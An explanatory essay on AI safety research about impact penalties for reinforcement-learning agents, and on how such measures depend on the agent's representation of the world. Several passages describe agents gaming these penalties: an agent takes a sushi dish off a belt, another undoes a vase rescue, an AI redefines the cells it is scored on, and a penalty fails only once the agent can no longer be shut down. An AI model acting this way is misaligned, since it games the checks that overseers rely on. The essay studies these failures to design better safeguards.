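# Impact measures that do not depend on how the world is represented

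## What the requirement says and how to state it precisely

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI agent's actions change things. Designers can subtract this score from the agent's reward as an impact penalty, so that the agent still earns reward for its task but loses some for whatever else it disturbs. The idea is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that a good reward is hard to write because the designer has to specify the task and also discourage every unwanted way of doing it, and that a reward that leaves something out can lead to harmful side effects. An impact penalty is an attempt to discourage these side effects without having to list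 them.

### Penalties and baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples. One robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette, which it cannot do without breaking eggs. Both are about to break something for good, but only the vase is avoidable. A flat ban on irreversible changes would save the vase and rule out the omelette, so they use a price instead. At each time step $t$ the agent receives

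$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $d$ is the impact score, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the score weighs. Suppose the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 extra point of reward, the omelette is worth 50, and either breakage scores 0.5. With $\beta = 10$ a breakage costs 5 points, so one robot walks around the vase and the other still cooks. With $\beta = 200$ it costs 100 points and nobody gets an omelette. In their experiments Krakovna and colleagues simply tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best. The approach is still in use: *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

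The symbol $s'$ stands for the baseline, which is the situation the formula compares with the agent's result. The agent's starting state, the obvious baseline, works badly when the world changes without the agent's involvement. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy environment in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent can keep its penalty down by taking the dish off the belt first. Two of the three types of penalty they tested with this baseline produced that behaviour.

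They also compared the result with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the beginning. This removes the reason to meddle with the sushi but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. If it is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt, and the vase would otherwise have broken, it can collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, so that the world matches the baseline again. Their preferred baseline is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action, which removes the incentive to undo the rescue. This baseline still relies on inaction being harmless. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car is negligible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that in this literature the baseline is a zero point for measuring change, not a standard for judging how well the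 agent performs.

Whatever the baseline, $d$ compares two states. A designer or a learning process must first determine which situations count as the same state, and this grouping is the agent's representation. The formula treats all situations in the same state as identical.

### Turner's list

In 2018 the alignment researcher Alex Turner posted a list of sixteen properties that an impact measure should have before anyone relies on it to restrain an arbitrarily powerful agent. For instance, the score should grow with the size and irreversibility of a change, and the designers should be able to bound the agent's impact before they switch it on. Four of the properties rule out some kind of dependence. Three of them require the measure to be goal-agnostic (it works with any original goal), environment-agnostic (it works in any computable environment) and value-agnostic (it uses no information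 about what humans want). Turner included value-agnosticism because people want an impact measure for the case in which the attempt to teach an agent human values has failed, and a measure that relied on the same teaching would fail too.

The remaining entry of the four, "representation-agnostic", reads "The measure should be ontology-invariant." An ontology here is the set of things a world model contains, such as objects, atoms or pixels. Turner's example of what to avoid was "change in object identities". An agent whose model contains only pixels could not use a measure that counts how many vases have turned into shards, because its model has no vases to count. For the contrasting good example, Turner wrote a placeholder in square brackets for some concept of impact that does not depend on any specific way of representing the world.

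His reason is that an agent should calculate roughly the same impact if it represents its perceptions differently but does the same things and has the same effects on the territory. The territory is the world itself, as opposed to the agent's map of it.

### Why the literal demand is too strong

Write a representation as a function $\rho$ that assigns every situation $w$ to a state $\rho(w)$. If $w$ is the outcome and $w'$ the baseline, the score is $d_\rho(\rho(w); \rho(w'))$. Read literally, Turner's entry demands that for any two representations $\rho$ and $\sigma$

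$$d_\rho(\rho(w); \rho(w')) \approx d_\sigma(\sigma(w); \sigma(w')).$$

This allows $\sigma$ to map every situation to the same state. The outcome then never deviates from the baseline, so the score is always zero. If all representations have to agree, every action must score zero under all of them, whether the agent stands still or burns the house down. Turner's "roughly" does not solve this, because it only relaxes the required score from zero to roughly zero.

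Probabilistic reasoning has a similar difficulty. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller consider the probability that an unknown object is colourful. Maximum entropy, a rule that spreads probability as evenly as the evidence permits, gives 1/2 if "colourful" is the only word available. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means at least one of them, then seven of the eight combinations of true and false make the object colourful, and the rule gives 7/8. Halpern and Koller proved that if a procedure ignores irrelevant information and its answers stay the same under every legitimate change of language, it can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows logically from the evidence.

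Halpern and Koller's definition of a legitimate change already excludes any translation that erases a distinction, so their result does not depend on the single-state trick. Their theorem is about inference and does not carry over to impact scores, but it is a reason to suspect that banning the single-state description might not be enough. They settled for invariance under a restricted class of changes.

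### Krakovna's repair

Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the work on the sushi and vase examples, proposed a restriction of the same kind for impact measures. She did so in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a forum thread that Turner opened in 2019, after talking the matter through with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. She began by arranging the layers of description in a chain, each of them a function of the one before:

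microstates → observations → macrostates → features

A microstate is the complete physical situation, down to the configuration of quarks. Observations are the data the agent receives, such as the pixels of a camera image. The agent's representation groups observations into macrostates and may then break each macrostate into features. The impact measure operates on macrostates.

Krakovna then limited the representations that have to agree. Call the function that records what people really value the true reward function, $r^*$. A representation $\rho$ is reward-compatible if it never merges two microstates that $r^*$ values differently:

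$$r^*(w) \neq r^*(w') \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(w) \neq \rho(w').$$

She defines a measure as representation-invariant if it gives the same scores under every reward-compatible representation. The single-state description is not reward-compatible, except in the unusual case where people value all situations equally.

A room contains a green vase, a blue vase or no vase, and its owner wants a vase but does not mind the colour. There are five ways to sort these three situations into states. Two are reward-compatible: one has a state for "vase" and a state for "no vase", and the other also separates green from blue. The remaining three are not, because they group "no vase" with at least one of the vases. An invariant measure must give the same score for removing the vase whether or not the agent sorts vases by colour. If the owner prefers the blue vase, only the sorting that separates all three situations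 is reward-compatible.

A distinction lost in the agent's observations cannot be recovered later in the chain. In the same thread, Krakovna mentioned poisonous gas as something that people care about but an agent might find hard to perceive. If the agent's sensors give identical readings with and without the gas, no way of sorting those readings is reward-compatible, and every measure passes the test because there is nothing to compare.

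Another drawback is that the definition mentions the true reward function. A measure that ignores human values could still happen to score equally across the whole set. But as Krakovna herself pointed out, its designer does not know the true reward and so cannot guarantee that the representation in use belongs to the set. She doubted that any measure could be both useful and truly value-agnostic, but did not much mind, so long as designing one stayed easier than teaching an agent human values in general. Daniel Filan, replying in the same thread, was more pessimistic. Running any computer that does important work shifts air molecules, which changes the weather, and then who meets whom and which children are born. Filan could not see how a measure would cope with this without a representation very close to the one humans use to judge outcomes. Supplying that representation might take as much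 human input as value learning, in which case one could do value learning instead. He called this view an impression more than a belief.

### Three things that "representation" covers

Turner's term "ontology-invariant" covers changes of quite different severity. The mildest is relabelling, which renames the states one for one without changing how the world is sorted into them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studied how an agent might transfer a goal from an old world model to a new one, and its first condition on any translation was that the labels of states should make no difference. Relabelling changes a formula's result only if the formula does something silly, such as treating state 7 as further from state 1 than state 2 is because of the numerals.

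Splitting and merging states, as with the coloured vases, is a more serious change because it can alter how many states there are and what each contains. Krakovna's definition is designed for this kind of change.

Replacing the whole ontology can change the states in ways that no splitting or merging could. De Blanc imagines an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which the model defines through the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Krakovna's chain starts from a fixed set of microstates, so it can handle this change only through observations. Her macrostates are groups of observations, and a camera delivers the same pixels whichever model of physics the agent uses. De Blanc knew that goals could also be defined by observations,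 but disliked this approach because people care about the environment, and an agent whose goal depends only on its inputs may tamper with them.

The line between splitting and replacement is not sharp, either. In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four locations and then learns that there are five, but none of the old locations has simply divided in two. His program searched for the translation under which each model best predicts the behaviour of the other. It matched the ends of the corridor with each other and assigned the new middle location to the two old inner ones with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The goal of standing at the right-hand end carries over unchanged. A score that depended on which inner location the agent occupied would become a blend of the old values.

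### Shah's objections and the withdrawal of the list

When the list appeared in 2018, Shah commented under the post that the properties seemed good but that he did not know how to formalise them well enough to check whether a given measure had them. Turner replied that several could be proved and that the agnostic ones should be obvious from a measure's design, but he conceded that two were subjective. Shah's doubt was justified, at least about representations. A year later Krakovna, who designs impact measures herself, wrote that she had not understood Turner's claim of invariance for his own method, attainable utility preservation. The claim became testable only with her definition.

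Shah's other objection was that the list might rule out every useful measure. He wanted a measure to block every extinction scenario while still allowing most of what people use AI for today, and he doubted that one could do this while being agnostic about values, goals, representations and environments all at once. If humanity had cared a great deal about staying better than machines at games, he argued, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe. He didn't see how a measure that does not depend on values could distinguish that world from ours. Turner answered that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for example by switching it off, and that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve their goals, while losing a game does not. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact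 and said he had yet to see one.

Shah also constructed a measure to show what the list of properties fails to exclude. The agent's utility is at most 1, doing nothing gives 0, and anything else incurs a penalty of 2, so the agent never acts. Shah argued that this penalty has nearly all the listed properties, though he conceded that it is not a natural concept and that its sensitivity to scale and irreversibility is debatable. Turner focused on that concession. The penalty is still fully independent of representation. It depends only on whether the agent acted, so redescribing the world cannot change it, and it satisfies both Krakovna's definition and Turner's wording. Invariance therefore does not show that a measure is good, although a lack of it can be grounds for rejecting one. By March 2019 Shah had summarized his view as a conflict between objectivity, safety and usefulness, and he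 expected that an objective and safe measure would have to sacrifice much of its usefulness.

On 31 July 2020 Turner added a note to the list saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures and referring readers to "Reframing Impact", a series of essays he had begun the year before. One of them, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), published under the name TurnTrout, returns to the example from the 2018 entry. It argues that impact is not primarily about the state of the world, so it is wrong, though tempting, to think of impact as a change in the positions of particles or the identities of objects.

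## Penalties on the distance between world states, and the problem of finding their variables

Early proposals measured impact by changes in the state of the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives several ways to score the difference between a world with an AI and the same world without it. The AI maximises $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at its task, $R$ is the impact score and $\mu$ is the weight on that score. The paper puts an upper limit on $u$ so that success at the task cannot outweigh a very large penalty.

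Their baseline is the world in which the attempt to switch the AI on failed. To give that world a definite probability, the designers send the "on" signal down a wire that runs through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ means that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ means that it doesn't. The AI predicts the future once assuming $X$ and once assuming $\neg X$, and $R$ measures how far the two predictions differ.

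A complete description of a world, down to the last particle, includes whether the AI is running in it, so every completely described world is impossible under either $X$ or $\neg X$. If the two predictions were about such worlds, they would have nothing in common, however harmless the AI was. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore sort the worlds into cells and treat all the worlds in one cell as equivalent, which they call coarse-graining. They write that it should not matter if the atoms of the US president are a little to the left of where they would otherwise have been.

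### Billions of variables

The cells come from a long list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if every variable has the same value in both. Writing $V_w$ for the list of values in world $w$, the score is

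$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|,$$

which is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any cell. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions if not billions of variables, as varied as possible, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they expect loopholes to become harder to find as it does.

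Because the formula compares predictions, it ignores effects that the AI cannot foresee. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and therefore changes the result of a very close election. They don't count this as high impact, since many other small things could have done the same. The same reasoning would answer Filan's worry about computers and the weather, provided the AI can't predict the weather it causes.

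Some variables must be excluded from the list. The AI's own electricity consumption differs between $X$ and $\neg X$ whatever the AI does, so including it would bring back the problem that coarse-graining was meant to solve. The whole county's consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise.

The variables on the list need not be well defined. The designers could define the closing numbers of the stock exchange as the output of a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire would carry noise or nothing, but the variable would still help sort worlds into cells, and with enough variables it doesn't matter if a few are odd. This is a fair reply to the complaint that nobody can define "stock exchange" precisely, but the AI would still have to find the wire in its own model of the world. Armstrong had acknowledged a similar difficulty in an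 earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where he wrote that the AI "needs a good ontology" to locate even the event $X$. He also warned that coarse-graining might group worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that people would consider virtually identical.

### What finer cells do to the score

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the only variable is whether a certain dam is open next year. The probability that it is open is 0.9 with the AI and 0.1 without it. The probability of each cell changes by 0.8, so $R = 0.8$.

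If the description also includes the last two digits of a lottery draw that the AI does not influence, each of the two cells splits into 100 equally likely ones. A cell such as "open, 37" has probability 0.009 with the AI and 0.001 without it, while each "closed" cell has probability 0.001 with the AI and 0.009 without it. The largest difference is now 0.008, so the penalty is a hundredth of what it was, even though the AI has done the same thing to the dam.

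Adding variables makes this worse. If the designers add twenty independent coin flips to the original description, $R$ falls below one millionth. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed the larger of them, so $R$ is always small when both predictions spread over a great many cells. Predictions normally spread this way when there are billions of uncertain variables, and the formula then gives a high score only if some complete list of values becomes likely. Following the advice to add more variables therefore weakens the penalty it was supposed to strengthen. Raising $\mu$ would compensate, but the right increase depends on the number of cells. Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote that continuous variables need "a sensible binning" and that softer versions of the maximum could work, but they give no rule for choosing the bins.

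An obvious repair is total variation distance, which adds up the differences over all cells $c$ and halves the result:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c \left| P(c \mid X) - P(c \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

This gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$ with two cells and $\tfrac{1}{2}(200 \times 0.008) = 0.8$ with 200 cells, so adding irrelevant detail does not change the result.

Adding detail that reveals whether the AI was on does change total variation distance. If the designers add the AI's power meter to the description, no cell is possible under both $X$ and $\neg X$, and the distance rises to 1. The distance is 1 even if the AI does nothing, so it no longer gives the AI any reason to prefer one action to another. Total variation distance never falls when cells split, and each new variable may carry some trace of the AI. The power meter is a legitimate addition under Krakovna's definition, because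 it merges no situations that people value differently. The repaired measure therefore fails her test too.

The designers could list forbidden variables, but they would have to decide which traces of the AI are only signs of its presence and which are effects that matter. This is easy for a power meter, but Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the mere fact that the AI did something might be reported and commented upon, and then affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. They suggest sealing the AI in a box that hides from outsiders whether it is active, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions and not from its existence.

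They also warn that if the designers define $R$ carelessly, the AI might change what $R$ measures by changing how it processes its inputs, since it calculates $R$ itself from its own predictions. The lottery example makes this danger more concrete, because an AI that could choose its own cells could cut its penalty a hundredfold without changing anything it does to the dam.

### Comparing futures without a list of variables

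Armstrong and Levinstein also looked for measures that would need fewer such choices. One replaces the variables with a large set of utility functions and takes the largest difference that $X$ makes to the expected value of any of them. Here too the designers have to leave out every utility function that depends directly on whether the AI was on, and they must also write the functions in terms of some set of states.

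Another measure counts an AI's impact as low if it is hard to detect. A hypothetical ideal reasoner receives random pieces of data about the world fifty years later. The measure is the share of the data that the reasoner needs before the evidence favours $X$ over $\neg X$, or the reverse, by an expected factor of ten. An AI that reshapes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small share is enough. But the share depends on how one divides the data into pieces. If a thousand records mention the AI, the reasoner will find a mention much sooner than if only one does, even if all thousand are copies.

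Their most abstract proposal compares only the shapes of the two predictions, such as their means, variances and peaks. The idea is that an uncontrolled AI would steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes, whereas the future without it would be spread widely. Calculating a mean or a variance requires a metric, which is a rule for how far apart two worlds are. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their descriptors depend on the metric, but hope that the results will be similar for a wide variety of natural metrics. They also concede that an AI might produce a prediction with the right shape in a world that it has optimised for its own task.

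The standard way to compare two probability distributions, Kullback-Leibler divergence, doesn't work here at all. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

and it becomes infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that $P$ considers possible. The prediction under $\neg X$ is certain that the AI is off, and the prediction under $X$ gives that zero probability. The divergence is therefore infinite whatever the AI does. Coarse cells that are possible under both predictions would make it finite again, but then someone has to choose the cells. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a family of bounded alternatives and leave open whether any of them works.

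### When the agent stops believing in atoms

All these measures assume that the agent will keep describing the world in terms of the same kinds of things. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example of how a penalty can fail when that assumption is false. Suppose the penalty is the distance between each atom's position and where it would have been had the agent done nothing, summed over all atoms. If the agent then learns more physics and adopts a model that contains only quarks, the model has no atoms to sum over, so the penalty is zero for every action.

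Counting the variables that an action affects leads to the opposite failure. Early in an agent's development, its model of the world may have few causal connections, so most actions seem to leave most of the world unaffected. A better model includes the tiny gravitational pull that twitching a thumb exerts on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Under that model, every action affects everything and receives the maximum penalty. Because the penalty is the same for all actions, it can't influence the choice between them, and the agent behaves as if there were no penalty. Arbital's discussion especially emphasizes the danger that the penalty could work throughout training and fail only once the agent is too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

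Arbital then describes what a distance would have to do to survive such changes. For every model the agent might adopt, it would have to supply a distance between any two outcomes and obey the usual rules for distances. It would measure the movement of atoms in a model made of atoms, and of quarks in a model made of quarks. In quantum physics, it would have to give roughly the same answer as particle motion instead of reaching its maximum for every action. It would also have to work for an agent that thinks in chess moves or blocks of space, so that designers could observe the penalty early in development. Turner's requirement adds that the numbers must agree across models. Multiplying all the distances in the quark model by a thousand would break no rule for distances, but the agent's penalties would jump when it switched from atoms to quarks.

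Months before publishing the list of properties, Turner had proposed a whitelist, a measure that depends on the ontology even more directly. The agent learns which changes from one kind of object to another are acceptable, such as an egg becoming an omelette, and incurs a penalty for any other. Arbital gives a reason to prefer this to a list of forbidden changes, which may not cover what an agent can do once it gains new abilities. But a whitelist only works with the categories in the agent's model. If the model groups vases and shards together as "ceramics", breaking a vase doesn't count as a change. If it sorts vases by colour, repainting one is penalised unless the whitelist allows it. Turner's later list gives "change in object identities" as an example of a bad measure, and that example applies to this proposal too.

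### Carrying a penalty into a new model

Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside an agent's world model, the things that a goal or penalty refers to. If designers could solve it, they could write a penalty about atoms or vases and have the agent apply it in whatever model it later used. De Blanc's work on translating goals, which the corridor example introduced, is an early attempt at part of this problem.

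de Blanc used models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading. Let $U$ assign a utility to every state of the old model, and let $\phi$ turn each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. Then $U \circ \phi$, which means applying $\phi$ first and $U$ second, assigns a utility to every new state.

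To find $\phi$, his program also looks for a map in the other direction. It translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, translates that result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same starting from an old state, and makes similar comparisons for the sensor readings. It then adjusts both maps to make the total Kullback-Leibler divergence across these comparisons as small as it can.

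The same map could also translate an impact score. For example, in the corridor that turned out to have five locations instead of four, we could translate each location with de Blanc's map and set the penalty for a step to the total variation distance between the results. A step between an end of the corridor and its neighbour then has a penalty of 1. A step into or out of the new middle location has a penalty of about 0.5, because the map spreads that location almost evenly over two old ones. The penalties for crossing the whole corridor still add up to 3, as they did before, but the steps no longer all have the same penalty.

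De Blanc observed that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the ends of the corridor, but the middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. The translation is worst at preserving whatever is new in the new model, so a penalty that relies on translation through the old model will register damage poorly when it affects things the old model did not contain.

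He also acknowledged that the method is ad hoc, covers only this one class of models, and requires too much computation for large ones. The corridor result was the best of ten runs, because the search often settled on inferior solutions. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same, and he left replacing them as an open problem.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a concept such as temperature, which de Blanc's other agent had to control, is certain to survive a change of ontology. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the observable world, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent has to account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that $Y_1$ provides no further information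 about $Y_2$ once the agent knows the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. A latent is redundant if $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are each enough on their own to work it out. A natural latent has both mediation and redundancy.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, an observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two well-separated portions. Given the temperature, the movements of the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

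They proved that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, exactly when hers is natural. Bob's latent must contain all the information that $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ share. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be worked out from either part alone, so it is part of that shared information and Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use either $Y_1$ or $Y_2$ as his latent, so each part alone must determine Alice's latent for the guarantee to hold.

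This would help an impact measure a good deal, because designers could restrict the variables to natural latents and know that any later model meeting the conditions still contains them. Total variation distance would suit such variables, because it stays the same when a translation relabels their values one for one. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell say that finding it is still hard work for the agents. Natural latents also don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't help designers choose which of them to penalise.

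A more serious difficulty is the assumption that both agents make the same predictions. An agent usually changes its ontology because its old predictions were wrong. Wentworth and Lorell had examined small disagreements in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose Alice is almost sure that a channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, while Bob is almost sure that its output has nothing to do with its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Yet Alice's natural latent contains the entire message, while Bob's is empty. A commenter replied that this sensitivity may be appropriate, since one short scientific paper can overturn a researcher's whole picture of the brain. That seems right about researchers, but a penalty defined on Alice's latent could have nothing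 left to measure after 50 bits of evidence. Wentworth and Lorell later added a bound for one way of constructing latents, which they described as mediocre.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers two observers who hold copies of the same random bit. If there is a one per cent chance that an unrelated bit has replaced one of the copies, the observers still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but there is nothing both can work out with certainty. Because real observations are noisy, exact natural latents hardly ever occur in practice. A follow-up, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), calculates the smallest possible errors when the observations follow a normal distribution. If a latent explains all the agreement between two nearly identical camera feeds, almost half a bit of the latent cannot be recovered from either feed alone. The post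 finds the same half bit when two people roll a loaded die separately, because combining their results halves the variance of the estimate however many rolls each has made. This is a mild problem for a penalty, since after ten thousand rolls each person's estimate is already so precise that halving its variance changes very little.

In a comment on *Natural latents*, the forum post about the paper, a reader said that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine, a limit that better mathematics would not remove. A coauthor agreed, and added that the theorem is still not robust when agents agree only approximately about what they observe. Krakovna's poisonous gas illustrates the reader's point. If no sensor reading reveals the gas, its presence can't satisfy redundancy, and a penalty restricted to natural latents would leave it out.

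## Penalties on losing access to states

Reachability penalties measure which states an agent can still reach, rather than how much the world has changed. To use one, a designer needs a list of states instead of a list of variables like Armstrong and Levinstein's.

### From unreachability to relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

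$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count as less reachable. If $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from $x$ to $y$.

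The simplest of these penalties is unreachability, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which measures how hard it is to get from the agent's state $s_t$ back to the baseline $s'_t$. Any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty of 1, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

The Box task shows how the unreachability penalty goes wrong. A robot has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. On a slightly longer route, the robot pushes the box to the right and could later push it back, but it would then be standing on the other side of the box. Because the state includes the robot's own position, the robot cannot restore the starting state on either route. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both, and the robot has no reason to take the longer one. In a 2021 episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research,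 Krakovna granted that one could call this an artifact of a toy environment, but she still found it instructive because it shows that irreversibility comes in degrees.

Relative reachability (RR) captures these degrees by looking at every state instead of only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

For each state $s$ in the set $S$ of all states, the formula takes the reachability of $s$ from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the agent's current state. It replaces negative results with zero, so that gaining access to one state can't make up for losing access to another, and then averages over all the states. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so that route now gets a higher penalty than pushing the box to the right.

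Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Without discounting, all four count as reachable while both vases are intact. Once the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach "both intact" or "only the second broken", so it has lost two of the four states and the score is 0.5. Breaking both vases would give a score of 0.75.

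They also tested a version that replaces $\max(\cdot, 0)$ with the absolute difference, so that it penalizes gains in reachability too. Another modification deals with delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off two steps later, a baseline that skips only the latest action also contains the broken vase. The modified formula therefore compares reachability along two simulated futures, in which the agent does nothing from the actual state onwards and from the baseline state onwards.

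### Every state counts equally

The factor $1/|S|$ gives each state the same weight. Whoever draws the boundaries between states therefore decides how much each kind of damage counts.

In an invented example with undiscounted reachability, a vase has $k$ intact states, which differ in where it stands on a shelf, and $m$ broken states, which differ in where the shards lie. The agent can slide the vase along the shelf or sweep the shards about, but it can't mend the vase. The agent can reach all $k + m$ states before the vase breaks and only the $m$ broken ones afterwards, so the penalty for breaking the vase is $k/(k+m)$. This is 0.5 with one state of each kind, 0.99 with 99 intact states and one broken state, and 0.01 with one intact state and 99 broken ones.

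The example can also include a wall that has one clean state and one marked state, and that the agent can mark irreversibly. Marking it scores 0.5, however many states the vase has.

| What the description records | Breaking the vase | Marking the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the vase is whole ($k=1$, $m=1$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three positions for a whole vase ($k=3$, $m=1$) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Three positions for the shards ($k=1$, $m=3$) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

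Suppose a robot can get a trolley out of the room only by knocking over the vase or scraping the wall. It scrapes the wall if the description records shelf positions, but breaks the vase if the description records where shards lie. Changing the penalty weight $\beta$ multiplies both scores by the same number, so it can't correct the ranking. All three descriptions are reward-compatible for an owner who cares only whether the vase is whole and the wall is clean, so RR fails Krakovna's definition. She reached the same conclusion about her own measure in the 2019 thread.

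The choice of description can also undo the improvement that motivated RR, its sensitivity to how much the agent breaks. Suppose there are a hundred vases and the description records whether each one is whole. Every breakage then halves the number of states the agent can still reach. Breaking one vase scores 0.5, breaking two scores 0.75, and breaking all hundred scores just under 1. Once the agent has broken ten, breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001 to the score. If the description instead records only how many vases are broken, there are 101 states, so breaking one vase scores about 0.01 and breaking all hundred scores about 0.99. An owner who cares only about how many vases survive has no reason to prefer either description.

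Merging states can also remove a loss altogether. Stuart Armstrong, who coauthored the low-impact proposals, imagined a robot that kicks a bucket of water into a pool. If the description records only the amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket and has lost nothing. Restoring the exact balance of salts would take a lot of work, and recovering the same molecules would be impossible. On AXRP, Filan raised the extreme case, where returning to a state means putting every air molecule back in its old position. Hardly any state reachable from the baseline would then remain reachable after the agent did anything else. Waving an arm would be penalized about as much as smashing a vase, so the penalty would no longer discourage the agent from causing damage.

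### Weights, distances and sets

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight $w_s$, because people often care much more about keeping some states within reach than others. Designers could learn these weights from human feedback. If the weights add up to 1 and the intact states together have a weight of 0.5, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 whether there is one intact state or ninety-nine. The penalty stays the same only if splitting a state divides its weight among the new ones. Ratings that people give to one state at a time don't divide this way. If people rate every intact state 9 and every broken state 1, the intact states have 27/28 of the total weight with $k=3$ intact states and $m=1$ broken state, but only 9/12 with $k=1$ and $m=3$.

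Krakovna's later work suggests a reason to divide the weights. She explained on AXRP that side effects matter because people may later want to do other things in the same environment, such as putting flowers in the vase. The penalty she derived from the agent's ability to carry out such future tasks is equivalent to RR in deterministic environments. A state's weight can then stand for the probability that somebody will want that state. Splitting "intact vase" into three positions doesn't make people three times as likely to want a whole vase, so the three positions should share its probability. But the future-task formula, like RR, gives every state equal weight. Better weights would require estimating what people are likely to want, so the measure would no longer be value-agnostic.

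Even with properly divided weights, discounting makes the score depend slightly on the description, because reaching one particular position takes longer than reaching whichever is closest. If three shelf positions lie one step apart and the discount factor is 0.99, breaking the vase scores 0.495 instead of 0.5. The difference is negligible compared with the changes in the table.

An appendix to the paper takes a different approach, intended for large environments in which an agent may be unable to reach a state exactly but able to reach a similar one. It introduces a distance $\delta$ between states and gives partial credit for coming close. Without discounting, reachability becomes

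$$R_{1,\delta}(x; s) = \max_\pi \lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(x_t^\pi,\, s)}\right],$$

where $x_t^\pi$ is the state the agent is in after following policy $\pi$ for $t$ steps from $x$. The credit is 1 for an exact match and approaches 0 as the distance grows. If all different states are infinitely far apart, the original definition returns.

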